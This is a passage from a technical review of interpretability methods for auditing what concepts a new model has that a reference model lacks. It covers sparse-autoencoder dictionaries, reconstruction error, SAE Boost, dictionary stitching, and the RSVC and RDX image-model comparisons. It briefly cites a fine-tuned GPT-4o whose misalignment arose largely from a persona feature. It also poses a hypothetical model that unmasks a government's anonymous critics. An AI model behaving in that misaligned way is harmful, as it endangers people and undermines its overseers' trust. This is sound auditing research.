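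The training objective favours the second arrangement. If blue is $(1, 0)$ and square is $(0, 1)$, a blue square produces the activation $(1, 1)$. Two separate features reconstruct this activation with strengths that add up to 2. A single feature with direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ does so with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which cuts the L1 penalty by 29%. Under a top-k rule, the compound feature uses one of the $k$ places instead of two. A dictionary can therefore contain a "blue square" feature even if the model represents colour and shape independently.

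To see how common such compounds are, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary, a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder vectors of the first, which had 49,152 features of GPT-2. The meta-SAE rebuilt each of these from about four of its own 2,304 features. It broke the "Albert Einstein" feature down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and the feature for the Android operating system into features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

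Compounds of familiar concepts can easily pass for new ones. A compound of two equally strong, perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, and a compound of three has 0.58. For GPT-2, Leask and colleagues classed a feature as novel when its highest similarity to any feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, so a compound of three such familiar features would count as novel.

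But a feature that breaks down into familiar parts may still contain something new. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. Given the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, but the four wrong answers were random features, so the test did not require it to tell Einstein from Max Planck, another famous German physicist. The difference between the two may lie in the 45% of the variance that the meta-SAE left unexplained.

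Better training has so far reduced the problem only slightly. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trained a dictionary and a meta-SAE together, and penalised features that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. On GPT-2 Large, this separated "too" meaning "excessively" from "too" meaning "also", which an ordinary dictionary had merged. But the average correlation between two features' activity fell by only 7.5%, and reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Levinson also points out that a single Einstein feature may be a perfectly good dictionary entry.

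The effect of a compound is not always the sum of the effects of its parts, so an auditor may not be able to safely ignore a compound just because its parts are familiar. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed random subsets of the 16 most active features on a prompt. In all 57 settings, adding up the effects of single features left some of the variation in the model's behaviour unexplained, though the amount was often small, for example about 2% for subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B. Single effects seem to predict combined effects less accurately on harder tasks. In a steering experiment on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, ranking combinations of features by their single effects gave a correlation of only 0.59 with the true ranking. Including the effects of pairs raised the correlation to 0.78.

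### A new ability without a new concept

Suppose two models have the same features. Both represent regional dialect, trade jargon and the time of day when someone posts online, and both can answer questions about each clue. When asked who wrote an anonymous post, the reference model uses only the most obvious clue. The new model has learned through reinforcement learning to list candidates and narrow the list one clue at a time. If each clue independently fits one person in 100, then in a city of a million, one clue leaves 10,000 candidates, two leave 100, and three leave one. The new model can therefore identify a government's anonymous critics when the reference model can't, but comparing their features would show no difference.

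The new model may have a new concept, such as "narrow the list again", but the reference may already have this concept from detective stories or medical diagnosis. The new model would then differ only in when it applies the concept, and the rule for that could be spread over many weights without having a direction of its own. Combinations of features that are active together more often in the new model are a better place to look, but a dictionary of 65,536 features has about 2 billion pairs and 47 trillion triples. The clues may also be active at different points in the text, so that no single activation contains the combination.

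Venhoff and colleagues found something similar in real models. They compared base models with "thinking" models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. For each pair, they sorted the thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step. For each kind, they learned a steering vector that makes the base model perform it. The base model then wrote the answer. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the thinking model's activations to choose which vector to apply.

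For four models trained purely with reinforcement learning, this steering closed about 76% of the accuracy gap on mathematics problems while affecting only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. Qwen2.5-32B rose from 69.5% to 95.5% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, compared with 97.2% for the thinking model. Randomly chosen vectors from the learned set, tested in two of the pairs, closed only 20% to 28% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, and that feature-level comparisons can miss such a change because they rely on the assumption that the difference consists of linear features.

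The experiment doesn't prove that the base models had all the necessary concepts. The team optimised the steering vectors to reproduce the thinking model's next tokens, so the vectors may not correspond to anything the base model uses by itself. The thinking model also had to keep running to select the vectors. But with so few vectors, steering alone seems unlikely to have supplied the answers.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can also produce new combinations of skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model that had already learned two ways of transforming a string learned to apply one after the other. It could then apply longer chains of transformations than any it had seen in that training. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical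 circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model could find shortened solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024.

Other experiments found less. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, saw no new strategies when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after training, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined two skills. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a plausible explanation for the disagreement. Reinforcement learning can reward a complete solution only if the model occasionally produces one. In Qu's experiments, some small models could perform every step reliably but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was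 enough for them to start improving.

This disagreement matters little to an auditor looking for new features, because on either view a model can become much more capable without learning new concepts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught a model two strategies, working forwards from the start and working backwards from the result. At first the model chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught it which strategy suited which problem, and its accuracy rose to at least 95% on problems harder than those it had first learned from. Models that had learned only one strategy levelled off at about 50% or 60%.

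It is also hard to show that the reference model lacks an ability. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts has only about a 1% chance of succeeding at all in 1,024 attempts. Qu notes that sampling cannot distinguish a solution with zero probability from one with a very small probability, and that a model may fail a test of a single skill because the test presents the skill in an unsuitable way.

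A dangerous ability could therefore arise without any exclusive feature, so we can only partly rely on new dangers showing up as new features. New features seem more likely when training introduces material from outside the model. Venhoff and colleagues also tested four models that had learned to reason by imitating text from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and found that steering the base model closed only about 11% of the gap. They suspect that imitation taught the models new kinds of reasoning step or substantially changed the old ones, although they may have failed to find the right steering vectors.

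## Reconstruction error as a sign of missing concepts

The easiest way to look for new features is to reuse an existing dictionary. An auditor can run the new model on a large body of text, try to rebuild its activations from the reference model's features, and look for inputs on which this fails. The auditor treats a failure as a sign that the input involves something the reference model lacks. Unlike translation into a fixed atlas, this method can at least show that none of the existing features fit. However, dictionaries leave large errors even on the models they were trained on, where nothing can be new.

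### Measuring the error

For an activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the *error vector* is $e = x - \hat{x}$. Its squared length shows how badly the dictionary did on one input. To summarise many inputs, researchers use the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over inputs. The FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that does no better than guessing the average activation every time. A very bad fit can push it above 1.

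A rare concept hardly affects the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Suppose a new concept appears in one token out of 10,000, and missing it adds an error of half the average per-token variance each time. The FVU then rises by 0.5/10,000, or 0.005 percentage points. An auditor therefore has to compare errors on individual inputs to detect such a concept.

Leask and colleagues ran a small test of this with two GPT-2 dictionaries, the larger of which has a feature for the phrase "make sure" that the smaller lacks. The smaller dictionary's mean squared error was 22% higher on inputs where that feature was active (3.292) than elsewhere (2.703). They saw a similar pattern when they averaged over all the features that had no close match in the smaller dictionary.

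So a missing concept does increase reconstruction error. But the larger dictionary, which has the feature, also had a higher error on the "make sure" inputs (2.518 compared with 2.225). About half of the smaller dictionary's extra error therefore seems to come from these inputs being harder to reconstruct in general.

### Why most of the error is not new

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part of a model's activations that dictionaries fail to reconstruct. They used published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations on text from the Pile. For each dictionary, they fitted a matrix that predicts the error vector from the activation, then tested it on held-out activations. They report that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable. A separate regression predicted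 over 90% of the variation in the error vector's length (its *norm*).

These round figures summarize wide ranges. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary, $R^2$ (the share of variation that a prediction captures) ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 for the vector and from 0.70 to 0.95 for its squared length. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that "about half" is an average over the positions in the vector, which can differ from the share of total variance predicted. Suppose the error had only two positions, one with variance 99, of which the matrix predicts 10%, and one with variance 1, of which it predicts 90%. The average $R^2$ would be 0.5, but the matrix would predict only about 11% of the total variance.

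Engels and colleagues suggest that much of the error consists of features that the dictionary has not learned yet, which could explain why the error's length is predictable. For example, if two missing features have perpendicular directions, and one has strength 3 whenever it is active and the other has strength 5, the squared length of the error is 9, 25 or 34, depending on which are active. The dot product of the activation with the vector $(3, 5)$, whose coordinates are along those two directions, gives the same numbers ($3 \cdot 3 = 9$, $5 \cdot 5 = 25$, and 34 for both). If each feature's strength varied, or if the directions overlapped, the prediction would be less exact but could still be good.

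They model the error as a sum of three parts:

$$e = \text{missing features} + \text{dense part} + \text{introduced error}.$$

The dense part is what the model represents without sparse directions, which might be noise or curved structure. The dictionary itself causes the introduced error, for example by getting a feature's direction or strength slightly wrong. Engels and colleagues argue that the linearly predictable error is mostly the missing features and the dense part, and that the rest is mostly introduced error. To test whether their method separates the dense part from the introduced error, they took reconstructed activations, whose features they knew, and added noise either to the activation or to the dictionary's output. Their estimates of the dense part and the introduced error had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the corresponding noise. However, the method did not work as expected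 when they used random vectors instead of a real dictionary's features.

Larger dictionaries reduce the predictable part, as one would expect if they learn more of the missing features. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size at a fixed sparsity. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the review gives the fitted curve as

$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317},$$

where $n$ is the number of features. According to this curve, a dictionary with 16,384 features leaves 31% of the variance unexplained and one with a million features leaves 22%. No dictionary of this kind would get below 18.6%, however large, though that limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone measured.

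All this error occurs when a dictionary is applied to its own model, so none of it can come from concepts that the model lacks. If a reference dictionary leaves 30% of a new model's variance unexplained, that figure alone is not evidence that the new model has new concepts.

Errors on individual tokens are of limited help in finding missing concepts. Engels and colleagues found that they could predict a large dictionary's squared error on a token fairly well by multiplying a smaller dictionary's error on that token by a constant. Larger dictionaries mostly fail in the same contexts as smaller ones, but by less. An auditor who lists the tokens with the largest errors in a new model will therefore probably get many that any dictionary would reconstruct badly.

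Linear predictability also does not separate new concepts from old ones. If the new model represents a new concept as its own direction, the activation contains that direction, so a linear map can probably predict the resulting error. The predictable part of the error then includes both the new concept and the familiar concepts that the dictionary failed to learn. An auditor might reasonably give the unpredictable part less attention, but that would not distinguish the two kinds of missing concept.

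### Three meanings of "dark matter"

Researchers often call the unexplained part of a model *dark matter*. The September 2026 review separates three quantities that they have reported under that name:

| What researchers measured | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Variance in activations that a dictionary fails to rebuild | Up to 35% in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Influence on the output that passes through error terms, when researchers trace a model's computation from feature to feature | 39% in an 18-layer model |
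| Prompts for which such a trace gave the researchers no satisfying explanation | About three quarters of those they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku |

These percentages have different denominators, so readers cannot average them or convert one into another. Only the first measures reconstruction error in the sense used here. The third depends on the researchers' judgement, which they describe as difficult to quantify precisely.

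The size of an error is also a poor guide to its importance. In one experiment that the review describes, researchers split the vectors for various concepts into two parts. The smaller part, selected for its influence on the words the model would later produce, held only about 6% to 7% of the variance. When they replaced it with the corresponding part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the larger part. In another case, the direction with the most variance had no function after the first position in the text, yet a dictionary had used 593 features to represent it. A dangerous new concept could therefore produce a smaller error than something irrelevant.

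A small error doesn't rule out missing concepts either, because a dictionary can rebuild an activation without containing its concepts. The review describes a test in which researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, two popular kinds of dictionary explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The best design recovered 43%. A dictionary with enough features pointing in different directions can approximate a direction it lacks by combining ones it has, much as the contract-law label absorbed the missing concept in the $(3, 4, 12)$ example.

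### Concepts that the training text left out

A dictionary's gaps depend heavily on its training text. A concept that rarely appears in that text contributes little to the average error, so training is unlikely to produce a feature for it, even if the model represents it well. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites the example of Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list every London borough even though its 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

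Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, found the same problem with a concept that matters for safety. They studied the "refusal direction" in the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a very small model. This direction is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They trained two dictionaries of the same size for this model, one on the Pile and one on chatbot conversations. A single feature from the conversation dictionary approximated the refusal direction better than a combination of 32 features from the Pile dictionary.

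The team then trained two more dictionaries on the base model. The base model's dictionary trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction more accurately than the chat model's own dictionary trained on the Pile. For this concept, the choice of text affected reconstruction more than the choice of model. The result comes from a single model, with one dictionary for each combination, but it shows how an audit could go wrong. An auditor who used the Pile dictionary as a reference might have mistaken refusal for a new concept merely because web text contains few refusals.

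Specialised text produces the same effect on a larger scale. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On medical text, these explained about 15% to 20% more variance than the general Gemma Scope dictionaries, and less of their remaining error was linearly predictable. They had features for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear, while the examples from a general dictionary included features for "often" and for "a" and "an". Gemma evidently represents these medical concepts, so a general dictionary's extra error on medical text is not evidence that Gemma lacks them.

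### Base dictionaries on chat models

The easiest real test is to apply a base model's dictionary to the chat version, which requires no translation. Earlier in 2024, Kissane's team tried this on Mistral 7B. The base dictionary explained 68% of the variance in the base model's activations and 61% in the chat model's. On the latter, a dictionary trained on the chat model explained 69%. The difference of about 8 percentage points is small considering how differently the two models behave.

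Those figures leave out a few activations with extreme lengths. These made up about 0.2% of the chat model's tokens, and nearly all were newlines or the marker that opens a text. Including them raised the base dictionary's mean squared error from about 1,300 to about 724,000, while the chat dictionary's error did not change noticeably. These tokens evidently did not indicate a new concept, although they would be the best candidates by the rule under test, since only the base dictionary failed on them. Another 5 million tokens of training on the chat model were enough to repair the base dictionary.

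The method failed completely on the first version of Gemma 2B. Even without the extreme activations, the base dictionary's error was about 16 times the variance of the chat model's activations. Fine-tuning had changed this model's weights by an unusually large amount. Such a failure shows that the model has changed throughout, but it doesn't identify a particular concept for an auditor to investigate.

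In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with three layers from each. They trained base dictionaries of 65,536 features on ordinary web text. To separate the effect of changing the text from the effect of changing the model, they first kept the base model and switched from web text to conversations, which raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. They then kept the conversations and switched to the chat model, which added another 2% to 3%.

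Most of the extra error thus came from the text. An auditor who compared the base model on web text with the chat model on conversations would have blamed the whole 7% to 8% on the new model. Running both models on the same text avoids this mistake. The effect was much smaller for Qwen 2.5, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base model's training data.

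They also looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, on which the two models' activations differed substantially (cosine similarity below 0.9). On these tokens, they divided the base dictionary's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the dictionary captured a good deal of what had changed. Only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

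Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing concepts instead of creating new ones, which they call *feature drift*. Their evidence fits this explanation, as does the finding that a persona feature already present in GPT-4o caused much of its misalignment after fine-tuning. But their evidence does not rule out rare new concepts. If the chat model had 100 new concepts, each active on a different one in 10,000 tokens, and each added an error equal to half the usual variance on those tokens, the total FVU would rise by only 0.5 percentage points. That is well within the 2% to 3% they observed.

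### Training a second dictionary on the errors

An error vector says that something is missing but not what it is. To find out, researchers can look for features in the errors themselves. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, call their version of this *SAE Boost*. They freeze an existing dictionary, run specialised text through the model, and train a second dictionary to rebuild the error vectors that the first one leaves. If $\hat{e}$ is the second dictionary's output, the combined reconstruction is

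$$x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}.$$

The second dictionary has no constant term in its decoder, so it adds nothing when none of its features are active. Since the first dictionary stays frozen, its features and their labels remain valid.

Koriagin and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B, with a first dictionary trained on English educational web pages, and on Llama 3.1 8B, with a published dictionary. Each second dictionary had 1,024 features, of which about five were active at a time, and trained on a billion tokens. The share of variance explained rose in every case:

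| Text | Qwen, first dictionary | Qwen, both | Llama, first dictionary | Llama, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |

For Qwen, the second dictionary removed about a third of the remaining error on chemistry and half of it on Russian. It also improved the model's predictions. Replacing Qwen's activations on Russian text with the first dictionary's reconstructions gave a prediction loss of 4.716, compared with 2.060 when both dictionaries were used. On general text, adding a second dictionary changed the explained variance by less than 1%.

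The Russian result is also an example of a false alarm. Qwen can read Russian, yet the dictionary that came from Qwen missed more than half of the variance on Russian text. Someone who treated that error as a sign of a missing concept would have concluded that Qwen doesn't know Russian.

The alternatives to SAE Boost each had a drawback. Continuing to train the first dictionary on chemistry raised its explained variance there to 0.837 but lowered it on general text from 0.719 to 0.448. Adding 1,024 blank features to the first dictionary and training only those worked slightly better than SAE Boost on chemistry and Russian but used more active features. For an auditor, the advantage of SAE Boost is that, by construction, it learns only what the first dictionary failed to reconstruct.

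To check whether the new features were really new, Koriagin and colleagues picked five chemistry features and looked up the three closest features in the first dictionary. For "oxygen in chemical contexts", these were numerical thresholds, names of people and risk-related phrases, none of which relate to oxygen. But the closest feature to "chemistry energy values" was a related one, for chemical reaction terms. Five hand-picked examples are not many, and comparing against single features cannot show whether a combination of old features could have represented the same concept.

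Good labels for the second dictionary's features would not prove that the first dictionary missed concepts either. Koriagin and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each feature's description predicts when the feature activates, and the second dictionary scored higher than the first (0.75 compared with 0.67). But Engels and colleagues also trained dictionaries on errors, one on the linearly predictable part and one on the rest. The dictionary trained on the rest left 59% of its target unexplained, compared with 54% for the other dictionary, and its features were only about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Yet Engels and colleagues think that the part that is not linearly predictable contains few missing features, so a dictionary can apparently find features with plausible descriptions even in error like this.

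### Telling additions from refinements

*Dictionary stitching* is a stricter test of whether a feature adds information. Leask and colleagues add a feature from a large dictionary to a smaller one and check whether the reconstruction error falls. They call the feature *novel* if the error falls, because it supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. They call it a *reconstruction* feature if the error rises, because the smaller dictionary already represented that information and now counts it twice.

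A little algebra shows where the line falls. Suppose the new feature has direction $d$, of length 1, and strength $z$ on some input where the small dictionary's error vector is $e$. Leaving aside a small adjustment to the bias, adding the feature changes the squared error by

$$\lVert e - z d\rVert^2 - \lVert e\rVert^2 = z^2 - 2z\,(e \cdot d).$$

This is negative only if $e \cdot d$ is greater than $z/2$, so adding the feature reduces the error only if more than half of its strength is still missing. Suppose a feature has strength 10. If the small dictionary already supplies 8, the error along $d$ is 2, and adding the feature changes it to $-8$, so the squared error rises from 4 to 64. If the small dictionary supplies only 3, the error goes from 7 to $-3$, and the squared error falls from 49 to 9. The feature counts as novel in the second case, even though the small dictionary partly covers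 it.

Swapping in a reconstruction feature requires removing the old features that represent the same information. Testing every combination would take too long, so as a shortcut, Leask and colleagues link features in the two dictionaries when the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors is above a threshold, and swap each linked group as a whole. They added the novel features and then swapped the groups, moving in steps from a 768-feature dictionary of GPT-2 to one with 12,288 features. Both kinds of step reduced the reconstruction error on average.

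The threshold for the similarity shortcut has to be recalibrated for each model. Exploratory tests led to thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. A Gemma feature with a similarity of 0.5 would count as novel under GPT-2's threshold but not under Gemma's. An auditor comparing two unfamiliar models has no standard threshold to use and would do better to measure the change in reconstruction error directly.

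Koriagin and colleagues compared SAE Boost with a variant of stitching. They continued training the first dictionary on specialised text, then moved the 1,024 features that had changed most back into the original dictionary. This explained only 0.590 of the variance on chemistry and 0.505 on Russian, far less than SAE Boost. They suspect that features that initially represent general concepts adapt poorly to specialised ones. The features that change most are apparently a poor guide to what a dictionary is missing.

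### What a new model would require

SAE Boost and dictionary stitching both measure what a dictionary lacks relative to its own model. Koriagin and colleagues changed the text, and Leask and colleagues changed the size of the dictionary, but neither group used a second model. Extending these methods to two models is simple in principle. An auditor would run the new model, reconstruct its activations with the reference model's dictionary, and then either train a second dictionary on the errors or stitch in features from a dictionary of the new model. However, the auditor would have to deal with several complications for the results to be meaningful.

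Unless the new model is a fine-tuned version of the reference, its activations must first be translated into the reference's activation space, which adds errors. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved a dictionary from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. They trained two affine maps, one from the larger model's activations to the smaller's and one back. A 9B activation passes through the first map, the 2B dictionary, and then the second map. The transferred dictionary left between 21% and 42% of the variance unexplained.

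Part of that error comes from the models' different numbers of dimensions rather than from missing concepts. The smaller model has 2,304 dimensions and the larger one 3,584, so activations mapped from the smaller model back to the larger one can only occupy a 2,304-dimensional subspace. Anything outside that subspace counts as error, even if the smaller model has the same concept. When Chen and colleagues mapped the larger model's activations to the smaller model's space and back without using a dictionary, the larger model's prediction loss still rose by 13%. They aimed to reduce the computation needed for training, and for pairs of smaller models, starting from a transferred dictionary saved up to half of it. They did not examine the errors for new concepts.

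The auditor would also need to know how large the error would be if nothing were new. They could run both models on the same text and compare the two errors, each as a fraction of the variance in that model's activations. If a passage has an error of 0.60 in the new model and 0.55 in the reference, it is probably just hard to reconstruct. A passage with errors of 0.30 and 0.10 is more likely to involve a new concept, even though its error in the new model is only half as large.

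SAE Boost allows several add-on dictionaries at once, which suggests a more thorough version. An auditor could train one add-on on the reference model's own errors, freeze it, and train another on the error that remains in the new model. The first add-on would learn many of the concepts that the reference model has but the original dictionary missed, such as Russian or chemistry. It would not capture the errors that the dictionaries themselves introduce, so the last add-on would still learn some features that don't correspond to new concepts.

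Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained on the same model can differ a lot, so a feature from the new model's dictionary may also lack a counterpart merely because of a different random start. A sensible control would be to train a second dictionary on the reference model and stitch its features into the first. If as many features count as novel in this control as in the comparison with the new model, the comparison gives no evidence of new concepts.

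Choosing the text is probably the hardest problem. Koriagin and colleagues knew they were looking for chemistry, so they could supply a billion tokens of it. They found that second dictionaries trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce the explained variance on general text by up to 31%. Someone looking for an unknown concept cannot collect 100 million tokens about it, and in general text the concept might be too rare for the second dictionary to learn. An auditor could instead collect the passages with the largest excess error and train on those, although none of these experiments tested this.

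The closest existing attempt is Wu and Che's reference atlas. They fitted the atlas to a language model they had not used to train it, then trained a second dictionary on the remainder, the part of the model's activations that the atlas did not reconstruct. For both Mistral and Qwen, more than half of the remainder would have been there even if they had included the model when training the atlas. The second dictionary learns from the whole remainder, so its features are only candidates for new concepts. To test a candidate, an auditor has to check the reference model's activations, which may contain the concept even though the atlas did not capture it.

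## Predicting a concept from the reference model's activations

An auditor can also check a candidate concept by training a simple function to predict, from the reference model's activations, how strongly the new model represents the concept on the same inputs. If the function predicts poorly on inputs it wasn't trained on, the reference may lack the concept. Unlike reconstruction error, this test examines one concept at a time, and it doesn't require the reference's dictionary to have a feature for the concept.

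Jiralerspong and Bricken's exclusivity score for language models similarly uses a linear map between models, but the most detailed studies of predicting a concept from the reference model's activations are on image classifiers and chess.

### Predicting one image classifier's concepts from another

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduced a method called RSVC. One pair it compared was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a small vision transformer. Both sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

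RSVC extracts concepts one class at a time. For the barbell class, it takes images that the new model classifies as barbells and cuts each into 16 patches, since a patch is more likely than a whole image to contain a single concept. It enlarges the patches, runs them through the model, and collects the activations in a matrix $A$ with one row per patch. It then factorises this matrix:

$$A \approx UW.$$

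$W$ is a small dictionary of ten concept directions, and $U$ contains the strength of each concept in each patch.

RSVC does the same for the reference model and pools the two sets of patches, so that both models process the same inputs. Let $u$ be the strengths of one of the new model's concepts on $n$ patches, and let $A_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference's activations. The method looks for weights $w$ that minimise

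$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert A_{\text{ref}}\,w - u\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The penalty, with $\lambda = 0.1$, favours predictions that use few neurons. The similarity score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths on held-out images. As a control, Kondapaneni and colleagues predicted each concept from its own model's activations, and these scores were significantly higher.

Comparing the two dictionaries directly would take less compute, but it tends to underestimate similarity. If one dictionary has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout and the other has two separate concepts, neither of the two closely matches the single one, even though both models represent the same information. However, a high prediction score doesn't show that the reference has a single feature for the concept. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based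 Representational Similarity*, found that training dictionaries to translate one model's activations into another's did not reliably make their concepts match one to one.

### Concepts that the other model could not predict

To test RSVC on a known difference, the team trained two small networks on bird photographs. For the first network, they added a pink square to 70% of the images of common eiders, a species of sea duck, so the square helped identify the species. For the second, they added it to half the images of every species, so it didn't help tell them apart. The first network developed a concept for the square, which the second network's activations predicted with a correlation of about zero. Those same activations predicted the first network's concepts for the eider's plumage and for water very well.

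The second network must have seen far more pink squares than the first, since they appeared in every class, but it had learned to ignore them. A prediction can therefore fail because the reference model discards the concept by the layer under study, even if the model has often encountered that concept.

In the ImageNet comparisons, most concepts scored above 0.6, but a few that mattered to the model's classifications scored low. For example, ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell that ViT-S's activations did not predict well. In the patches with the largest errors, the prediction was too high for weight plates and gym equipment, and too low for people near the equipment. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that ViT-S has no feature for "hands lifting weights". ViT-S is still slightly more accurate on ImageNet overall (81.3% compared with 79.8%), so it evidently doesn't need this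 concept to reach that accuracy.

They also checked whether prediction errors affect the new model's behaviour. They replaced one concept's actual strengths with the predicted ones, rebuilt the activations, and let the model finish classifying the image. Worse predictions changed the output more when the concept was important, but made no difference when it was unimportant. Most of the difference in behaviour came from concepts with medium similarity and medium importance, so a list of concepts that are clearly absent from the reference model would leave out much of what distinguishes the two models.

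A low score also doesn't show which model has learned more. When the team added photographs of cars to one bird classifier's training data, the classifier developed concepts that the original could not predict, including one for a racing stripe. But it also became worse at predicting the original's concepts.

### RDX: finding inputs that only one model groups together

RSVC can only test concepts already in its dictionary. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) describes RDX, a method that needs no dictionary or training. RDX looks for groups of images whose representations are similar in model $A$ but not in model $B$.

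For each image $i$, RDX ranks all the other images by their distance from it in each model. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the ranks of image $j$ in the two models, the difference score is

$$G = \tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{D_A - D_B}{\min(D_A, D_B)}\right).$$

Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to close neighbours. Suppose $\gamma = 0.1$. If $j$ is the nearest image to $i$ in model $A$ and the 101st nearest in model $B$, then $G = \tanh(-10) \approx -1$. If the ranks are 500 and 600, the gap is still 100, but $G$ is only about $-0.02$.

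RDX then converts each score $G$ into a link strength between the two images, $e^{-5G}$, which is about 148 for the first pair and 1.1 for the second. A clustering algorithm groups strongly linked images, and the user sees nine images from each group.

The team first tried this on models with known differences. They trained one classifier of handwritten digits to give upside-down digits the same labels as upright ones, and another to give them separate labels. RDX showed that the first classifier mixed upright and upside-down 6s, 7s and 9s. In a test closer to looking for a missing concept, they represented bird photographs by scores for 112 features that people had defined, then made a second version without the score for spotted wings. RDX's groups from the reduced version mixed birds with spotted and unspotted wings, while its groups from the full version contained mostly birds with spotted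 wings.

Ordinary dictionary methods did much worse. They usually produced nearly identical sets of images for both models, because they display the images on which a concept is strongest, and those images tend to be the same for similar models. In one comparison, an SAE made a digit classifier with 94% accuracy look better organised than one with 98% accuracy.

RDX also found differences that nobody had planted. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared DINO with its successor DINOv2 on photographs of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys. DINOv2 had separate groups for tan gibbons and white-cheeked gibbons, while DINO had groups for primates behind fences and siamangs on grass. They also compared CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, with a version fine-tuned on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist. The fine-tuned version grouped maples more by species, and CLIP possibly more by colour.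 In one group of nine images, mostly silver maples, a classifier identified eight correctly from the fine-tuned model's activations and four from CLIP's. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) used a related method and showed that CLIP groups dogs mainly by posture and DINOv2 by breed.

These results show which concepts each model emphasises, but a model may also represent concepts that it doesn't emphasise. The primates could be classified almost as accurately with DINO (91.8%) as with DINOv2 (92.1%). Another group, maples with autumn leaves, seemed to be unique to CLIP. RDX no longer selected that group when the team first fitted a linear transformation to make the fine-tuned model's activations as similar as possible to CLIP's. The fine-tuned model could evidently represent autumn leaves but gave them less weight. An auditor looking for missing concepts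 should therefore align the models before using RDX, though the team warns that different alignments might fit equally well and lead to different groups.

### AlphaZero's concepts and human chess

When a model outperforms people, an auditor may want to know which of its concepts humans lack. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human play lacks.

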